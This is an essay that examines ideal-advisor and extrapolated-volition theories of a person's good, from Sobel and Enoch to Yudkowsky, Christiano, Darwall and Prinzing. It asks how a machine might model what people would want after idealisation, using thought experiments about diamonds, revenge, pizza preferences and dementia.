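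The ice cream is a favourable example, because everyone assumes that the taster was looking for a flavour she would enjoy. A journal referee suggested that the test might then show her only the means to an end she already had, as happens when someone tells Fred where the diamond is. Sobel answers that Enoch can't rely on this, because Enoch makes the same complaint about theories that count only some of a person's actual desires. This is a fair answer to Enoch, but it doesn't show that information can also improve what people want for its own sake, which is what the lifeguard case seemed to involve.

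Accurate information can also make a desire worse. Suppose a woman loves holding her small grandson's hand. Somebody gets her to picture the harmless bacteria on it, as vividly as Brandt requires, and she no longer wants to hold it. She now knows more about the hand, so Sobel's test seems to favour her disgust over her affection. Sobel could reply that picturing the bacteria has made her forecast worse, since holding the hand would be as pleasant as ever if she weren't thinking about them. That seems right, but then someone has to decide which true facts belong in an accurate picture of an option, and Enoch can ask what guides that decision.

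Sobel's reply also supports less than Yudkowsky's proposal needs. It justifies adding knowledge and whatever abilities a person needs to take that knowledge in. Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't guarantee an accurate forecast. But Yudkowsky also wants people to be more like the people they wished they were. If you wish you were more patient, making you more patient may change what you want from a holiday without giving you a better idea of what any holiday would be like.

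Another of Rosati's proposals, from 1996, might cover such changes. It appeals to the desires people would have under conditions they themselves find authoritative, at least when sober and aware. If you trust the wishes you form after a good night's sleep more than those you form at midnight, then C includes a good night's sleep. Sobel resists the proposal, though he thinks it keeps a person's good closer to the person than Enoch's appeal to actual desires does. Its advantage is that the authority for each change comes from the person. But it will do little for someone who is sure their snap judgments are the ones to trust.

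### Later replies

Sobel's answer did not satisfy Enoch, whose reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, begins again from the observation that these philosophers rarely count all of our actual responses, and favour some over others. The argument has continued since, and PhilArchive's *Citations of Why idealize?* lists many of the papers.

One of them, by Marko Jurjako (2017), compares value with colour. On some theories, a shirt is red because of how it looks to people, yet we judge its colour in daylight rather than under an orange street lamp. So a property can depend on our responses even though some conditions for responding are better than others. This seems to weaken Enoch's watch argument. But although people agree that daylight is right for judging a shirt's colour, they don't agree on the right conditions for judging how to live, and anyone who writes out C has to choose those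 conditions.

Many followers of David Hume hold that no rational principle governs what people may want, and also that desires based on misinformation can't give anyone reasons to act. Jay Jian (2020) argues that to justify the second claim, they need a principle about which desires are feasible, and that such a principle is already a partly substantive standard for desires. If he is right, even the easiest step in C, correcting a false belief, is less neutral than it looks.

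Stéphane Lemaire (2016) would drop idealisation and rely only on a person's actual attitudes. Enoch's question then no longer arises, but Lemaire has to explain why nobody should hand the thirsty man his glass. He could say that the man actually wants to quench his thirst safely, but a similar answer is less convincing for the lifeguard.

Dale Dorsey, by contrast, argues that subjectivism requires idealised attitudes. He thinks that critics and defenders have both overlooked how different the roles of idealisation can be, and that most subjectivists have idealised in the wrong way. Peter Königs (2022) doubts the starting point many of these philosophers share. He argues that nobody has satisfactorily stated what it means for a person's good to "fit" or "resonate with" that person. Without such a statement, it is hard to say how much idealising would be too much.

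### Defining a person's good and finding it

The theories so far try to define a person's good, but a helper has to find out what it is in a particular case. Physicists define the metre by how far light travels in a tiny fraction of a second, while a carpenter uses a tape measure. The definition has to be right about every length, but the tape can be slightly wrong and still be useful, as long as the carpenter knows roughly how wrong it might be.

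Some objections to idealisation matter much less when it is used as a method than when it is used as a definition. Derek Baker (2015) argues that, with certain provisos, you can't both predict what you will do and rationally deliberate about whether to do it. A being that knew everything could therefore never deliberate about what to do, so theories that explain our reasons by the choices of a perfectly rational, omniscient agent must fail. A helper can instead ask what Fred would choose if he had looked in the boxes, which doesn't require him to be omniscient.

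The circularity about benevolence is also less serious in practice. People choose a kind doctor without defining kindness. A machine would still need some way to recognise a kind advisor, but its designers could perhaps give it examples instead of a definition.

Economists already have a method of this sort, called *preference purification*, in which they try to work out what people would prefer if they made no errors. Critics say that it assumes an implausible rational agent hidden inside each person. Lukas Beck (2023) replies that economists can avoid this assumption if they treat rationality as structural (a person's attitudes fitting together) rather than as a way of reasoning. This makes the method more plausible, but consistency alone doesn't determine what the person would prefer. The student with the reversed bets could become consistent either by lowering his price for the long shot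 or by choosing it over the safe bet.

A method seems able to answer Enoch's question if there is an independent truth about what Fred wants. Improving the model of Fred would then help it track that truth, as charging the battery of an ordinary watch helps it track the time. But the method is only as clear as the truth it aims at. If the target is Fred's considered wish, someone still has to say what kind of reflection that wish requires, and Enoch can ask why that kind should count.

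Writers on AI disagree about whether Yudkowsky was offering extrapolated volition as a definition of what is good for someone or as a method for learning it. Some read it purely as a method, by which a first machine could learn what is good for people accurately enough to decide what sort of superintelligence to build. A definition has to be right even in strange and rare cases, whereas such a machine could make some errors as long as the result was a good place to live. One can overstate this contrast, because a definition needn't be more precise than the thing it defines. For example, a definition of "heap" shouldn't give an exact number of grains.

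Arbital's page doesn't fit this reading well. Before it turns to AI, it presents extrapolated volition as a theory of what people mean when they ask what is right. On this theory, they are asking what an idealised version of themselves would want. That is a definition, though of what is right rather than of what is good for one person.

Yudkowsky has used chess to explain how the two are connected. Someone writing a chess program is helped by defining a good move as one that leads to a win against the opponent's best replies, but not by a philosopher's remark that good moves are wise and well informed. No computer can search far enough ahead to apply the definition throughout a whole game, but the programmer now knows what to approximate. Ideal advisor theories appeal to Yudkowsky for a similar reason, because they describe steps, like the changes in C, that a computer could carry out at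 least roughly.

If this is what he intended, the objections to the definitions matter to his method after all, because a machine that approximates a bad definition will get closer to the wrong answer as it improves. Chess also differs from Fred's case because its rules settle what counts as winning. A programmer who takes a bad shortcut in chess will see the program lose, but nobody has a comparable rule that would reveal a machine's bad shortcut in working out what Fred would want after fifty more years of growing up.

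## Choosing what to change in the model, in what order, and where to stop

Yudkowsky offers a list of changes to make to the modelled person, rather than rules like those of chess. The changes include knowing more, thinking faster, being more the person one wished to be, and growing up further together with other people. He calls the wording poetic and explains each phrase separately.

### More knowledge and more thought

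To illustrate knowing more, Yudkowsky returns to Fred and the diamond and adds a stubborn Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong. Yet this Fred would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty.

A procedure could give the modelled Fred the missing fact in two ways. It could show him the evidence, but he might dismiss it and go on asking for A. Or it could write the belief straight into his mind. He would then ask for B, but the change would also have removed some of his stubbornness. Both methods seem to count as knowing more, although they give different answers.

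One possible change to the model is to have the person think faster. Suppose you plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week to think, you would see and prefer a neat method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. The extra thought changes only your method, and you still want the banana. Yudkowsky also uses "thought faster" to include thinking better, for instance with more neurons.

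Thought can also change what you want. In an example from Arbital, you want revenge on the Capulet family, but a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations could persuade you to give it up. The example doesn't specify who does the talking, and the Capulets' other enemies might be able to persuade you to want revenge again.

### Fred's plan to kill Steve

To make someone more the person they wished to be, a procedure has to use that person's own ideals. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. Yudkowsky imagines looking inside Fred's mind and finding that he hates Steve and has made up the rest to justify himself. Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The procedure treats these attitudes very differently:

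| Fred's attitude | What the procedure does with it |
|---|---|
| He hates Steve | Reduces it |
| He thinks Steve needs to be stopped | Sets it aside as an excuse |
| He believes hatred never justifies killing | Keeps it |
| He hopes to become a celestial being who hates nobody | Drops the celestial being and keeps the wish not to hate |

If Fred hated less, he would reject the plan and be horrified that he had ever made it. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve.

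Fred's moral belief would lead him to condemn the plan once he learned that he was acting out of hatred, but he might then look for a better excuse. The procedure tells him his motive and also reduces the hatred itself. His wish to be someone who doesn't hate justifies reducing the hatred rather than his scruples. Yudkowsky also stipulates that this wish would grow stronger over the years, even after Fred stopped believing in celestial beings, so it isn't just a product of that belief.

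If Fred hated Steve just as much but thought himself a coward and longed to be a man who could kill an enemy without flinching, the same rule would reduce his scruples and return a firmer wish to kill Steve. If the longing also grew stronger over the years, Yudkowsky's check wouldn't catch this. Yudkowsky adds that he wouldn't murder Steve for Fred in any case, because his own ethics forbid it, but that doesn't change the procedure's finding about Fred.

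Arbital has a similar example with lower stakes. You think you want to outlaw green shoes out of kindness, but if you saw a printout of your emotions, you would notice how bitter you are towards people who wear them, and change your mind. Here self-knowledge is enough to change your preference. Arbital also lists some self-control among its improvements, but warns that this raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control which others.

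Yudkowsky would let Fred help to answer that. Before asking what Fred wants, we would ask whether he wants a particular desire to count towards his volition. Someone with a deeply repressed wish to kill, who consciously thinks murder is wrong, would presumably say no. The Fred who has just decided on murder might say yes, so it matters whether we ask him before or after reducing his hatred.

### Growing up with other people

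Yudkowsky wants the procedure to model people growing up among others, as real people do, rather than making all their decisions alone in a padded cell. He hopes this will capture the social forces that make people nicer. He grants that social interaction is probably too complicated to predict, but thinks the same is true of a single person's future wishes, so in both cases the procedure has to calculate a range of possible outcomes.

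Who Fred spends his time with matters, however. He may come to like Steve if he spends his next fifty years among Steve's friends, or hate him more if he spends them among people who have always hated Steve's family. Yudkowsky's word "together" helps a little, because Fred's companions would be improving too. Yudkowsky also expects people's extrapolated wishes to rule out some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. But the procedure needs a first version of those wishes before it can use them to choose the influences, and that first version may already have been shaped by influences that should have been ruled out.

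### Spread, muddle and distance

The more a procedure changes someone, the less certain and recognisable the answers are likely to be. Yudkowsky describes this with three measures, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace.

*Spread* is how widely the possible results vary. There is little spread if you will predictably want a banana tomorrow, and more if there is a 30% chance that you will, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to calculate. *Muddle* is how far the results contradict each other. If you would not want a banana once you had one, but would complain indignantly if you didn't get one, your wishes are muddled. Better forecasting can reduce some kinds of spread but not this muddle, because you will be dissatisfied either way.

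*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now:

| Distance | How you would react | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | It is your actual decision | Fred asks for box A |
| Short | You would readily agree once someone explained it | Fred wants box B |
| Medium | You would need long education and argument, and then find it obvious | Fred doesn't want to kill Steve |
| Long | You would find it incomprehensible | See the cheesecake below |

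Yudkowsky suspects that the Steve case would count as short-distance if people routinely altered their own minds. Fred's regret after becoming less hateful would then seem as ordinary as his regret after opening the wrong box.

Distance also depends on how reliable each step of the extrapolation is. Suppose that each change in C has a 95% chance of going right, and mistakes are independent and never cancel out. After ten changes, the chance that everything has gone right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. After fifty, it is about 8%. Real steps aren't equally reliable, but small errors add up in a long extrapolation.

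Making more changes to the model doesn't always increase spread. Someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. But if they are unsure what kind of person they want to be, that doubt could affect millions of later decisions.

Yudkowsky would let distance and spread weaken a "do this" much faster than a "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that your unimaginably distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason you could understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

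This makes sense when "don't" keeps options open, as it usually does with things that are hard to replace. It works less well when doing nothing is also irreversible. A distant self who warns a sick man against a new medicine may be protecting him or letting him die, and one could equally phrase the warning as "let the disease run its course".

Yudkowsky therefore sets no fixed stopping point. A procedure can go on, but people should trust its positive advice less and less as it does. Railton's idea that a person's good mustn't be alien to them would set a firmer limit. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* applies this idea to the ends by which we judge someone's life. This limit would exclude the cheesecake, however reliable the steps that led to it. Yudkowsky comes close to agreeing. He can imagine handing the world over to a volition he doesn't understand, but he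 would want to understand the reason for doing so.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Some people's preferences are inconsistent even before anyone changes the model. Arbital describes someone who would choose onions over pineapple on their pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. No set of scores fits these choices, because onions would have to score both higher and lower than mushrooms. Experimenters can produce circular preferences like these by choosing three options so that each pair draws attention to a different quality.

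A person can also end up with circular preferences by following a rule of thumb. Suppose she rates the toppings on three qualities and, when offered two slices, picks the one whose topping is better on more of them.

| | Taste | Texture | Novelty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onions | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Pineapple | 5 | 9 | 4 | 18 |
| Mushrooms | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |

Onions beat pineapple on taste and novelty, pineapple beats mushrooms on taste and texture, and mushrooms beat onions on texture and novelty. If she compares two toppings and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins.

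Arbital suggests four ways to help such a person:

1. Give them the pizza they would pick if they had to choose among all three at once.
2. Work out which pizza would make them happiest to eat, by the emotional intensity as measured in neurotransmitters, and offer them that.
3. Let them pick their own toppings, and mainly make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.
4. Work out what they would ask for if they understood their own circular preferences.

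In the table, the first two remedies might both favour pineapple, if she would add up the scores when she saw all three and if the total reflected her enjoyment. Yet she would still swap the pineapple for onions if offered. So these remedies trust one of her ways of choosing over the others, rather than uncovering a hidden ranking behind her choices. The third remedy avoids this, and works because the circle covers only a small part of what she wants. For example, she still prefers any of the three to poison.

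Arbital also lists some bad responses. A helper could refuse to deal with her, or just make error noises. It could bring green peppers because the helper likes them, although she would prefer any of the other three. Or it could bring pepperoni, which would taste best to her, although she is a vegetarian. The pepperoni example shows that the second remedy needs a limit: the helper should use enjoyment to choose only among pizzas that her principles allow. It therefore has to know that she avoids meat on principle rather than because of the taste, which a list of her past orders wouldn't show.

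### The order of the changes

Arguments can work like the pizza toppings. Suppose someone's support for a proposal starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Argument A moves it halfway from its current level to 100, and argument B moves it halfway from its current level to 0.

| Order | After the first argument | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 75 | 37.5 |
| B, then A | 25 | 62.5 |

The same person hearing the same two arguments ends up for or against the proposal depending on their order. This is *path dependence*, and repeating the arguments doesn't remove it. If they keep alternating, support soon swings between about 33 after each B and about 67 after each A. With ten such arguments, the last determines half of the final opinion and the first less than a thousandth.

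Not every mind's conclusions depend on the order in which it hears arguments. Suppose argument A doubles the odds a person would give in favour of the proposal, and argument B halves them. If the person starts at even odds, hearing A first moves them to 2 to 1 and hearing B first moves them to 1 to 2, but the second argument brings them back to even in both cases. So one could try to remove path dependence by first changing how the person weighs arguments. But some changes must still come before others, because nobody can judge a proof before learning its notation.

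A procedure could also run every order and report all the results. Here, half the modelled people would end up at 37.5 and half at 62.5. The average is 50, an opinion that none of them ends up with. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders, so in practice the procedure would have to sample them.

Choices add to the problem, because people learn what they like partly from what they have already chosen. In *Preference Change Through Choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) examine how this feedback may steer people through life, and they doubt that careful calculation guides all the many decisions that lead someone from early childhood to a career such as taxidermy. If the model has Fred live another fifty years, he will make many such decisions, and some of his later wishes may have started with something he picked almost at random.

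Yudkowsky accepts much of this. Different reasonable definitions of volition might improve themselves into the same final definition, or into several, each best by its own standard. In the second case he doesn't much mind which one we get, as long as the world is a nice place to live. He notes that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could also make a huge difference to the future. This attitude is sensible when all the endpoints are good, but it is less comforting if Fred spares Steve after hearing B last and kills him after hearing A last.

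### Knowing many lives from the inside

A fully informed person would know what it would be like to live every life open to them. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that a theory of well-being that depends on such knowledge is unworkable.

This is difficult partly because people seem to learn some things only by living through them. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes two definitions from the philosopher L. A. Paul. An experience transforms you *epistemically* if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without that kind of experience. It transforms you *personally* if it substantially changes your point of view, and with it your core preferences or your sense of what it is like to be you. Moving to a monastery might do both. You would learn what monastic life is like, but by then you might judge everything as a monk does.

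Sobel and Rosati both object that no single mind could hold all this knowledge. As Shemmer summarises them, comparing the lives would require taking up conflicting points of view at once. To compare a life of untroubled faith with a life of cheerful atheism, you would have to see the first as the believer does, without any doubt, while also seeing the second as the atheist does.

Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* outlines Sobel's argument and collects some replies. In a 1997 thesis, Beaulieu argues that a good enough memory would let someone appreciate different points of view without holding them all at once. Anton Tupa, in a 2006 thesis, thinks that knowing facts about a life is enough to judge it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. This is more plausible than it sounds, since a reliable friend who tells you that you would love pineapple gives you a good reason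 to try it, even though you still don't know the taste.

Living a life can also make you a worse judge of it. Yudkowsky points out that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, and he doesn't want a machine to treat that as a reason to give him any. He wants the procedure to judge possible experiences by his present values, including his concern for his future selves, rather than simply adopt what each future self wants.

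If the ideal self does have to live the lives, it could live them one after another. But then each life would affect the experience of the next. Someone who had already lived through 1963 would not be shocked again by the news of President Kennedy's assassination. To prevent this, the ideal self could forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end.

Sobel also objects to this, because suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like having lived it, so the ideal self could end up misjudging how good the life was. He adds that the process might drive the ideal self mad.

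In another reply that Gwern collects, Stephen Campbell has the ideal self compare the lives two at a time, as often as necessary. A life gets two points for each win and one for each comparison that is too close to call. Repeating the comparisons should correct many memory errors, and Campbell accepts a ranking that is only roughly right, since people make such comparisons every day. But he ranks lives by how good they feel, and he allows that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, which they would not want for themselves.

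Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom studied W.J., who temporarily lost her memory of past events after a head injury. She judged her own character traits while she had amnesia and again after she recovered, and her answers were consistent. If this holds more widely, an ideal self could forget its earlier lives without losing its sense of who it is. That would help it judge by steady standards, but it would also make it harder to experience a very different life as the person living it would. W.J. is only one patient, and she forgot only her own past for a time, so her case is weak evidence about someone who has to forget a hundred lives and then remember them all.

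Gwern replies that Sobel asks too much, because Sobel's argument assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Without that assumption, incomplete information and occasional contradictions no longer disqualify a judge. A commenter defended ordinary judgment with an example. Anyone can tell that Alice, who spends her one day of life reading a good book, has a better life than Bob, whom angry baboons spend the same day beating up. Gwern answered that solving one easy case doesn't solve the general problem. You can see that a program consisting of the word "halt" will halt, but Turing proved that no method can tell whether every program will halt. Gwern is right about what a definition of well-being requires, but the ordinary judgment the commenter defended is enough for a helper.

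Another commenter, torekp, suggested that if some well-informed versions of you recommend life A and others recommend life B, perhaps neither is better. That would also deal with the problem Sobel calls "too many voices", which is that your informed self at twenty and your informed self at fifty may disagree. Others would let the different versions vote, using a model the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for weighing moral theories. But somebody has to decide which versions get a vote, and if most of the possible lives would drive you mad, a random selection would consist mostly of mad versions.

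Two further objections concern the judge's character. Shemmer reports Rosati's worry that full information would change someone's personality so much that we couldn't be sure they hadn't acquired repugnant traits. Murphy quotes Sobel's view that the limits removed by full information play a fundamental role in shaping our ability to value things as we do. For example, a parent may treasure a child's first steps partly because they happen only once, but someone who had lived through thousands of childhoods might not treasure them.

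Murphy suggests that a theory that demands less information might escape these criticisms. For a helper, that means adding to the model only information that bears on the decision. If your friend is choosing between two jobs, it would be useful to include how she would feel after a year in each, but the model doesn't need to include the experience of being a monk.

### Contempt for the actual self

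Sobel's last objection is that a near-perfect self might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. You might feel something similar if you imagined yourself with severe brain damage. Your reaction would reflect how much you had lost, but the injured person might be enjoying their life.

Yudkowsky has suggested that this contempt comes from a known bias that makes people feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. Suppose the ideal self rates its own life at 100, the actual person's life at 40 and death at 0. Measured from the ideal self's life, the actual life is a loss of 60, which feels like −120, and death is a loss of 100, which should feel like −200. Death seems better than the actual life only if the ideal self measures the life from 100 but treats death as neutral. Yudkowsky would have the modelled self rate the outcomes themselves instead of the gains and losses.

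A reader of the Arbital page proposed stopping the idealisation earlier, by giving the better self only the knowledge and skills that you could get with enough time and resources. That self would see you as misinformed rather than hopeless, and would know how to improve your situation, so it would be less likely to recommend death. This works well for a healthy person of twenty, but might be less reassuring for someone of ninety who would need another forty years of study.

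Gwern thinks Sobel's fears of madness and contempt come from imagining the ideal judge as a human, when it could be a system without those weaknesses. That may be so, but the less human the judge is, the more easily the actual person can object that it isn't really them.

### Leaving the mind as it is

All these difficulties come from altering the modelled person's mind. One could instead leave the mind alone and give it better conditions in which to think. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, worked out a proposal of this kind. According to EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, the term means specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, and not by listing them. In outline, Christiano's procedure goes like this:

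1. Record enough about a real person to pick out a mathematical model of them, which predicts how they would respond to anything they might see or hear.
2. Describe, also in mathematics, a simulated place in which this person has an immensely powerful computer and as much time as they like.
3. Ask the person to write down a goal for the AI, in the form of an exact rule that scores possible outcomes. They can study, run experiments, and simulate other people to help them, or even a whole society.
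4. Define the AI's goal as whatever they finally submit.
5. Have the AI act on its best estimate of that answer. It needn't run the simulation, just as a mathematician can have good grounds for expecting a result that nobody has calculated.

In the schema, M is a very accurate model, and C changes the person's surroundings but not their mind. The question q is as hard as the one Yudkowsky asked the hunter-gatherer Fred, but the person can take a million years to answer it.

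The main attraction is that the designers don't have to decide in advance what would make someone wiser. If the person thinks more patience would help, they can try it on a copy of themselves and see whether they approve of the result. They can also test for path dependence by having a thousand copies read the same books in different orders and comparing their conclusions.

But the person keeps their faults as well. If Fred goes into the simulation hating Steve, nothing makes him examine that hatred, and he has plenty of time to improve his plan for acting on it. Yudkowsky's procedure would find the hatred and reduce it, while Christiano's would give Fred the means to do this himself and let him decide whether to use them.

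Even a person whose mind is left unaltered will change a lot if they think for ten thousand years. To limit this, they could start a fresh copy of themselves every morning and let it read the notes from the day before. Each copy would then be close to the original person, but could use only the ideas it could absorb in a day. They would also have to avoid thinking in isolation, in what Yudkowsky calls a padded cell. Simulated company would help, although the person might choose company that agrees with them.

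Christiano claims that his proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precise statement of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He doesn't think it adequately solves the problem of controlling AI.

### Minds that offer no direction

A six-month-old in Christiano's simulated room would have little use for the computer, and altering the infant's mind instead isn't clearly better. Yudkowsky points out that a volition extrapolated from the infant alone might lack the moral and social complexity to want what adults would call rescue. More knowledge and faster thinking might produce a kind of super-infant rather than an adult. The idea that infants should grow up to be like us comes from genes and parents, and isn't yet in the infant's mind.

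Yudkowsky thinks that diverting infants from becoming human would mean following a philosophical argument to a disastrous conclusion, but he doesn't consider the question settled. A civilisation used to much stranger minds might let the super-infants develop in their own way. Or it might define a range of acceptable minds and require everyone outside it to grow into it, so that a six-year-old would have to reach eighteen before deciding what to become next.

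Arbital includes very young children among the people whose wishes a machine should extrapolate. One reason is that they will live in the future the machine helps to shape, and another is that their relatives might take offence if it left them out. Including them doesn't settle what C should contain. If C contains a normal childhood, somebody has to choose which one, and a childhood in Lisbon would lead to different wishes from one in Osaka. Some wishes would hardly vary, because nearly every adult the child could become would be glad to have been fed and kept out of pain.

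Arbital is more reluctant to extrapolate other animals' preferences. It warns that extrapolated mammals might have very strange preferences and could choose a world in which they become god-emperors and rule over other animals that suffer. It suggests that people may be right to care about animals' welfare without extrapolating their wishes.

Unlike infants, people with dementia have a past that could guide the extrapolation. They may also know more about themselves than their memory loss suggests. Klein and Gangi review evidence that people can lose memories of events while their general knowledge of their own character stays largely intact, and discuss the implications for Alzheimer's disease and other conditions. Someone who can't remember her career may still know that she is stubborn and likes her privacy.

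Suppose a retired judge once said that she would want no treatment if she developed dementia. She now has dementia and spends contented afternoons in the garden. She gets an infection that antibiotics would cure. If C restores her memory and reasoning, the model becomes the judge again, and she may view the woman in the garden with the contempt that Sobel feared, and refuse the antibiotics. If C only adds an explanation simple enough for the woman to follow, she will probably accept them. Restoring her memory and reasoning treats the dementia as a fault to remove before asking, while adding an explanation treats it as part of the person whose wishes the helper is trying to find. Yudkowsky's list doesn't settle which is right, because "knew more" could describe either.

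## Whether extrapolation is empathy or idealisation

A helper who explains the antibiotics to the woman in the garden relies on empathy, while one who first restores the judge's memory idealises her. Whether extrapolation is empathy or idealisation affects whose answer should count when the two lead to different answers.

Extrapolation can't be only empathy in the strict sense, because a perfect simulation of Fred asks for box A. A broader kind of empathetic helper works out from the inside what a person cares about, then uses everything the helper knows to serve those concerns without altering them. An idealising helper changes the modelled person for the better and serves whatever the changed person wants.

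### Four cases

| Case | Empathetic helper | Idealising helper | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred doesn't know that the diamond is in box B | Gives him B | Gives him B | Yes |
| Someone plans to get a banana with far too many ropes | Shows them the simple way | Shows them the simple way | Yes |
| Fred has a wish to kill Steve that he disowns | Finds the wish and the disapproval, and has to weigh them | Sets the wish aside | Not reliably |
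| A student is content to drift through college | Leaves the student to drift | Depends on who decides what counts as better | Only if the student decides |

In the first two cases, the person is mistaken only about how to get something they already want, so it makes no difference whether we say the helper understood them or improved them. Errors that affect what a person wants, like those of the student with the reversed bets, are harder because a helper who empathises finds two sincere answers and has to idealise the person to choose between them.

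The helpers can disagree about Steve because a desire that Fred disowns can still be strong. If the empathetic helper serves Fred's wishes in proportion to their strength, and his hatred is stronger than his disapproval of it, the helper will act against Steve. A defender of empathy could answer that anyone who really understood Fred would know that he doesn't regard this desire as his own. That is a good answer, but it ranks Fred's attitudes by whether he endorses them rather than by how strongly he feels them, which is already a step towards idealisation.

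In *My Empathy Is Rarely Kind*, John Wentworth describes classmates who got into one of the best colleges in the world and then followed the path of least resistance for four years. He was disappointed because he could see what they might have been. If Wentworth extrapolated such a student's wishes, he might count ambition as an improvement, and the improved student would regret those four years. But if the student has thought about it and likes an easy life, the ambition comes from Wentworth. The same problem arises with much uglier values, where it is more tempting to add one's own improvements.

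### Caring about the person

Extrapolating a person's preferences could be seen as caring about them rather than improving them. In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) defines a person's good as what one ought to want for them insofar as one cares about them. This definition doesn't refer to an improved version of the person.

Depression shows why this might be attractive. A depressed man may prefer to stay in bed, even though he admits that he would enjoy an evening with friends and benefit more from it. He doesn't see why that matters, because he doesn't think he is worth caring for. If you empathise with him, you imagine feeling worthless, and staying in bed seems reasonable. Darwall says that if you sympathise with him, you see him as anyone who cared about him would, and his welfare seems important.

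An idealising helper could also recommend the evening out, by modelling the man without his depression and predicting what he would want. But this helper has to guess what he would be like without a depression he may have had for thirty years, which somebody who cares about him doesn't need to know.

Darwall's theory also offers a way to avoid the circularity that Shemmer found in appeals to a benevolent advisor. Darwall accepts that he can't define care in terms of welfare, but he doesn't think he needs a definition. He argues that care is a natural psychological state, and that we can recognise and refer to it much as people referred to water before they knew what it was made of. He adds that we explain why someone wants a friend's good by their care for the friend, and never the reverse.

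This is only partly convincing. It is hard to imagine a man who cares deeply about his friend but has no wish for her to fare well. If that wish is part of what "care" means, the definition still seems to rely on the idea of a person's good.

The definition also depends on the word "ought". In another of Darwall's cases, a novelist happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold 12. Two people who care about him can agree on all the other facts but disagree about whether this pleasant illusion is good for him. Darwall uses the case to show that the concept of welfare is about what one ought to want, and not just about facts. But it also shows that caring isn't enough to settle the answer, because one of the two wants the wrong thing for the novelist and the theory needs a standard for saying which. Railton idealised the person whose good was in question, while Darwall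 idealises the person who cares, by requiring them to want what it is rational to want.

What is good for people can also differ from what they want. Suppose a woman would choose to give her brother a kidney, however much she knew and however long she thought about it. Her extrapolated preference is to give it, even if keeping it would be better for her. Darwall insists on this distinction because otherwise nobody could knowingly sacrifice their own good for something they valued more.

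Darwall uses *respect* to mean taking seriously what someone wants from their own point of view. When a toddler refuses broccoli, a parent can treat the refusal as merely evidence about what is good for the child, such as how miserable eating it would make him. Once the child is a competent adult, his will counts in its own right. Darwall associates respect with empathy, and care with sympathy. In his terms, then, working out a person's volition is closer to respecting them than to caring for them.

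### Caring about what the person cares about

Michael St. Jules puts empathy more directly at the centre of ethics in *Radical empathy*, a sequence of five essays. He complains that nearly every ethical view overlooks some of what people care about, or attributes concerns to them that they don't have. He proposes caring about what they care about, rather than about their pleasure or satisfaction. If a mother and child are distressed because someone has separated them, they want to be together again, and a drug that cheered them up would not give them that.

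In the fourth essay, St. Jules argues that directly maximising most measures of welfare on a person's behalf could justify replacing most or all of what that person cares about. Suppose a machine scores Fred's life from 0 to 100 by how far he gets what he wants, and has an even chance of finding him a diamond. His expected score is 50. If the machine rewires him to want gravel instead, it can raise his score to 100. But Fred cares about diamonds and has never cared about his score, so radical empathy gives no reason to rewire him. This puts a useful limit on the changes in C, since a change isn't an improvement just because the changed Fred would be more satisfied.

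The sequence is less purely about empathy than its title suggests. St. Jules repeatedly says he wants to capture what we "(would actually)" care about, and "would" allows some idealisation. He is inclined to count only what people care about for its own sake, and sees no need to adopt their mistaken beliefs about how to get it. On this view, the thirsty man's wish to drink from the poisoned glass does not count. An idealising helper reaches the same result by telling the modelled man about the poison.

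### Telling a machine to love people

Love might be an easier goal to give an AI than an extrapolated volition. Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, proposes starting with an AI of roughly human ability and giving it the final goal of loving humanity. As the AI became more capable, it would better understand what love is and requires. Prinzing means the love between close friends or relatives, and the compassion people feel for someone in distress. He cites a study in which people found it "very contradictory" to say that two people loved each other if neither was invested in the other's well-being.

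A machine that loved people equally wouldn't grant their every wish. Suppose Bea wants a house by the sea. If Abe loves her, he will try to get her one unless he sees a reason not to. He won't if he thinks the house would be bad for her, even if she disagrees. If Abe and Bea fall out and Abe wants to see her destitute, a machine that loved them equally wouldn't help him.

Prinzing thinks this is better than Yudkowsky's proposal for two reasons. The first is complexity. To extrapolate Abe's volition, a machine would have to model how he learns and thinks, improve both, and work out whose company would make him wiser. It would then have to resolve any contradictions, check the result against the actual Abe, and repeat the process for eight billion other people. It would also have no examples to learn from, since nobody has seen an extrapolated volition, whereas it could learn about love from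 the relationships all around us.

Prinzing's other reason is that extrapolated volitions may agree on very little beyond basic needs. Yudkowsky's machine would have to leave a disputed question alone, but a loving machine could still act. If a hermit wants a farming society without money and a hedge fund manager wants a free market, the loving machine could give each of them a part of the planet. Prinzing concedes that the idealised hermit and manager might agree to the same arrangement, but he doubts that an idealised neo-Nazi would compromise with his opponents.

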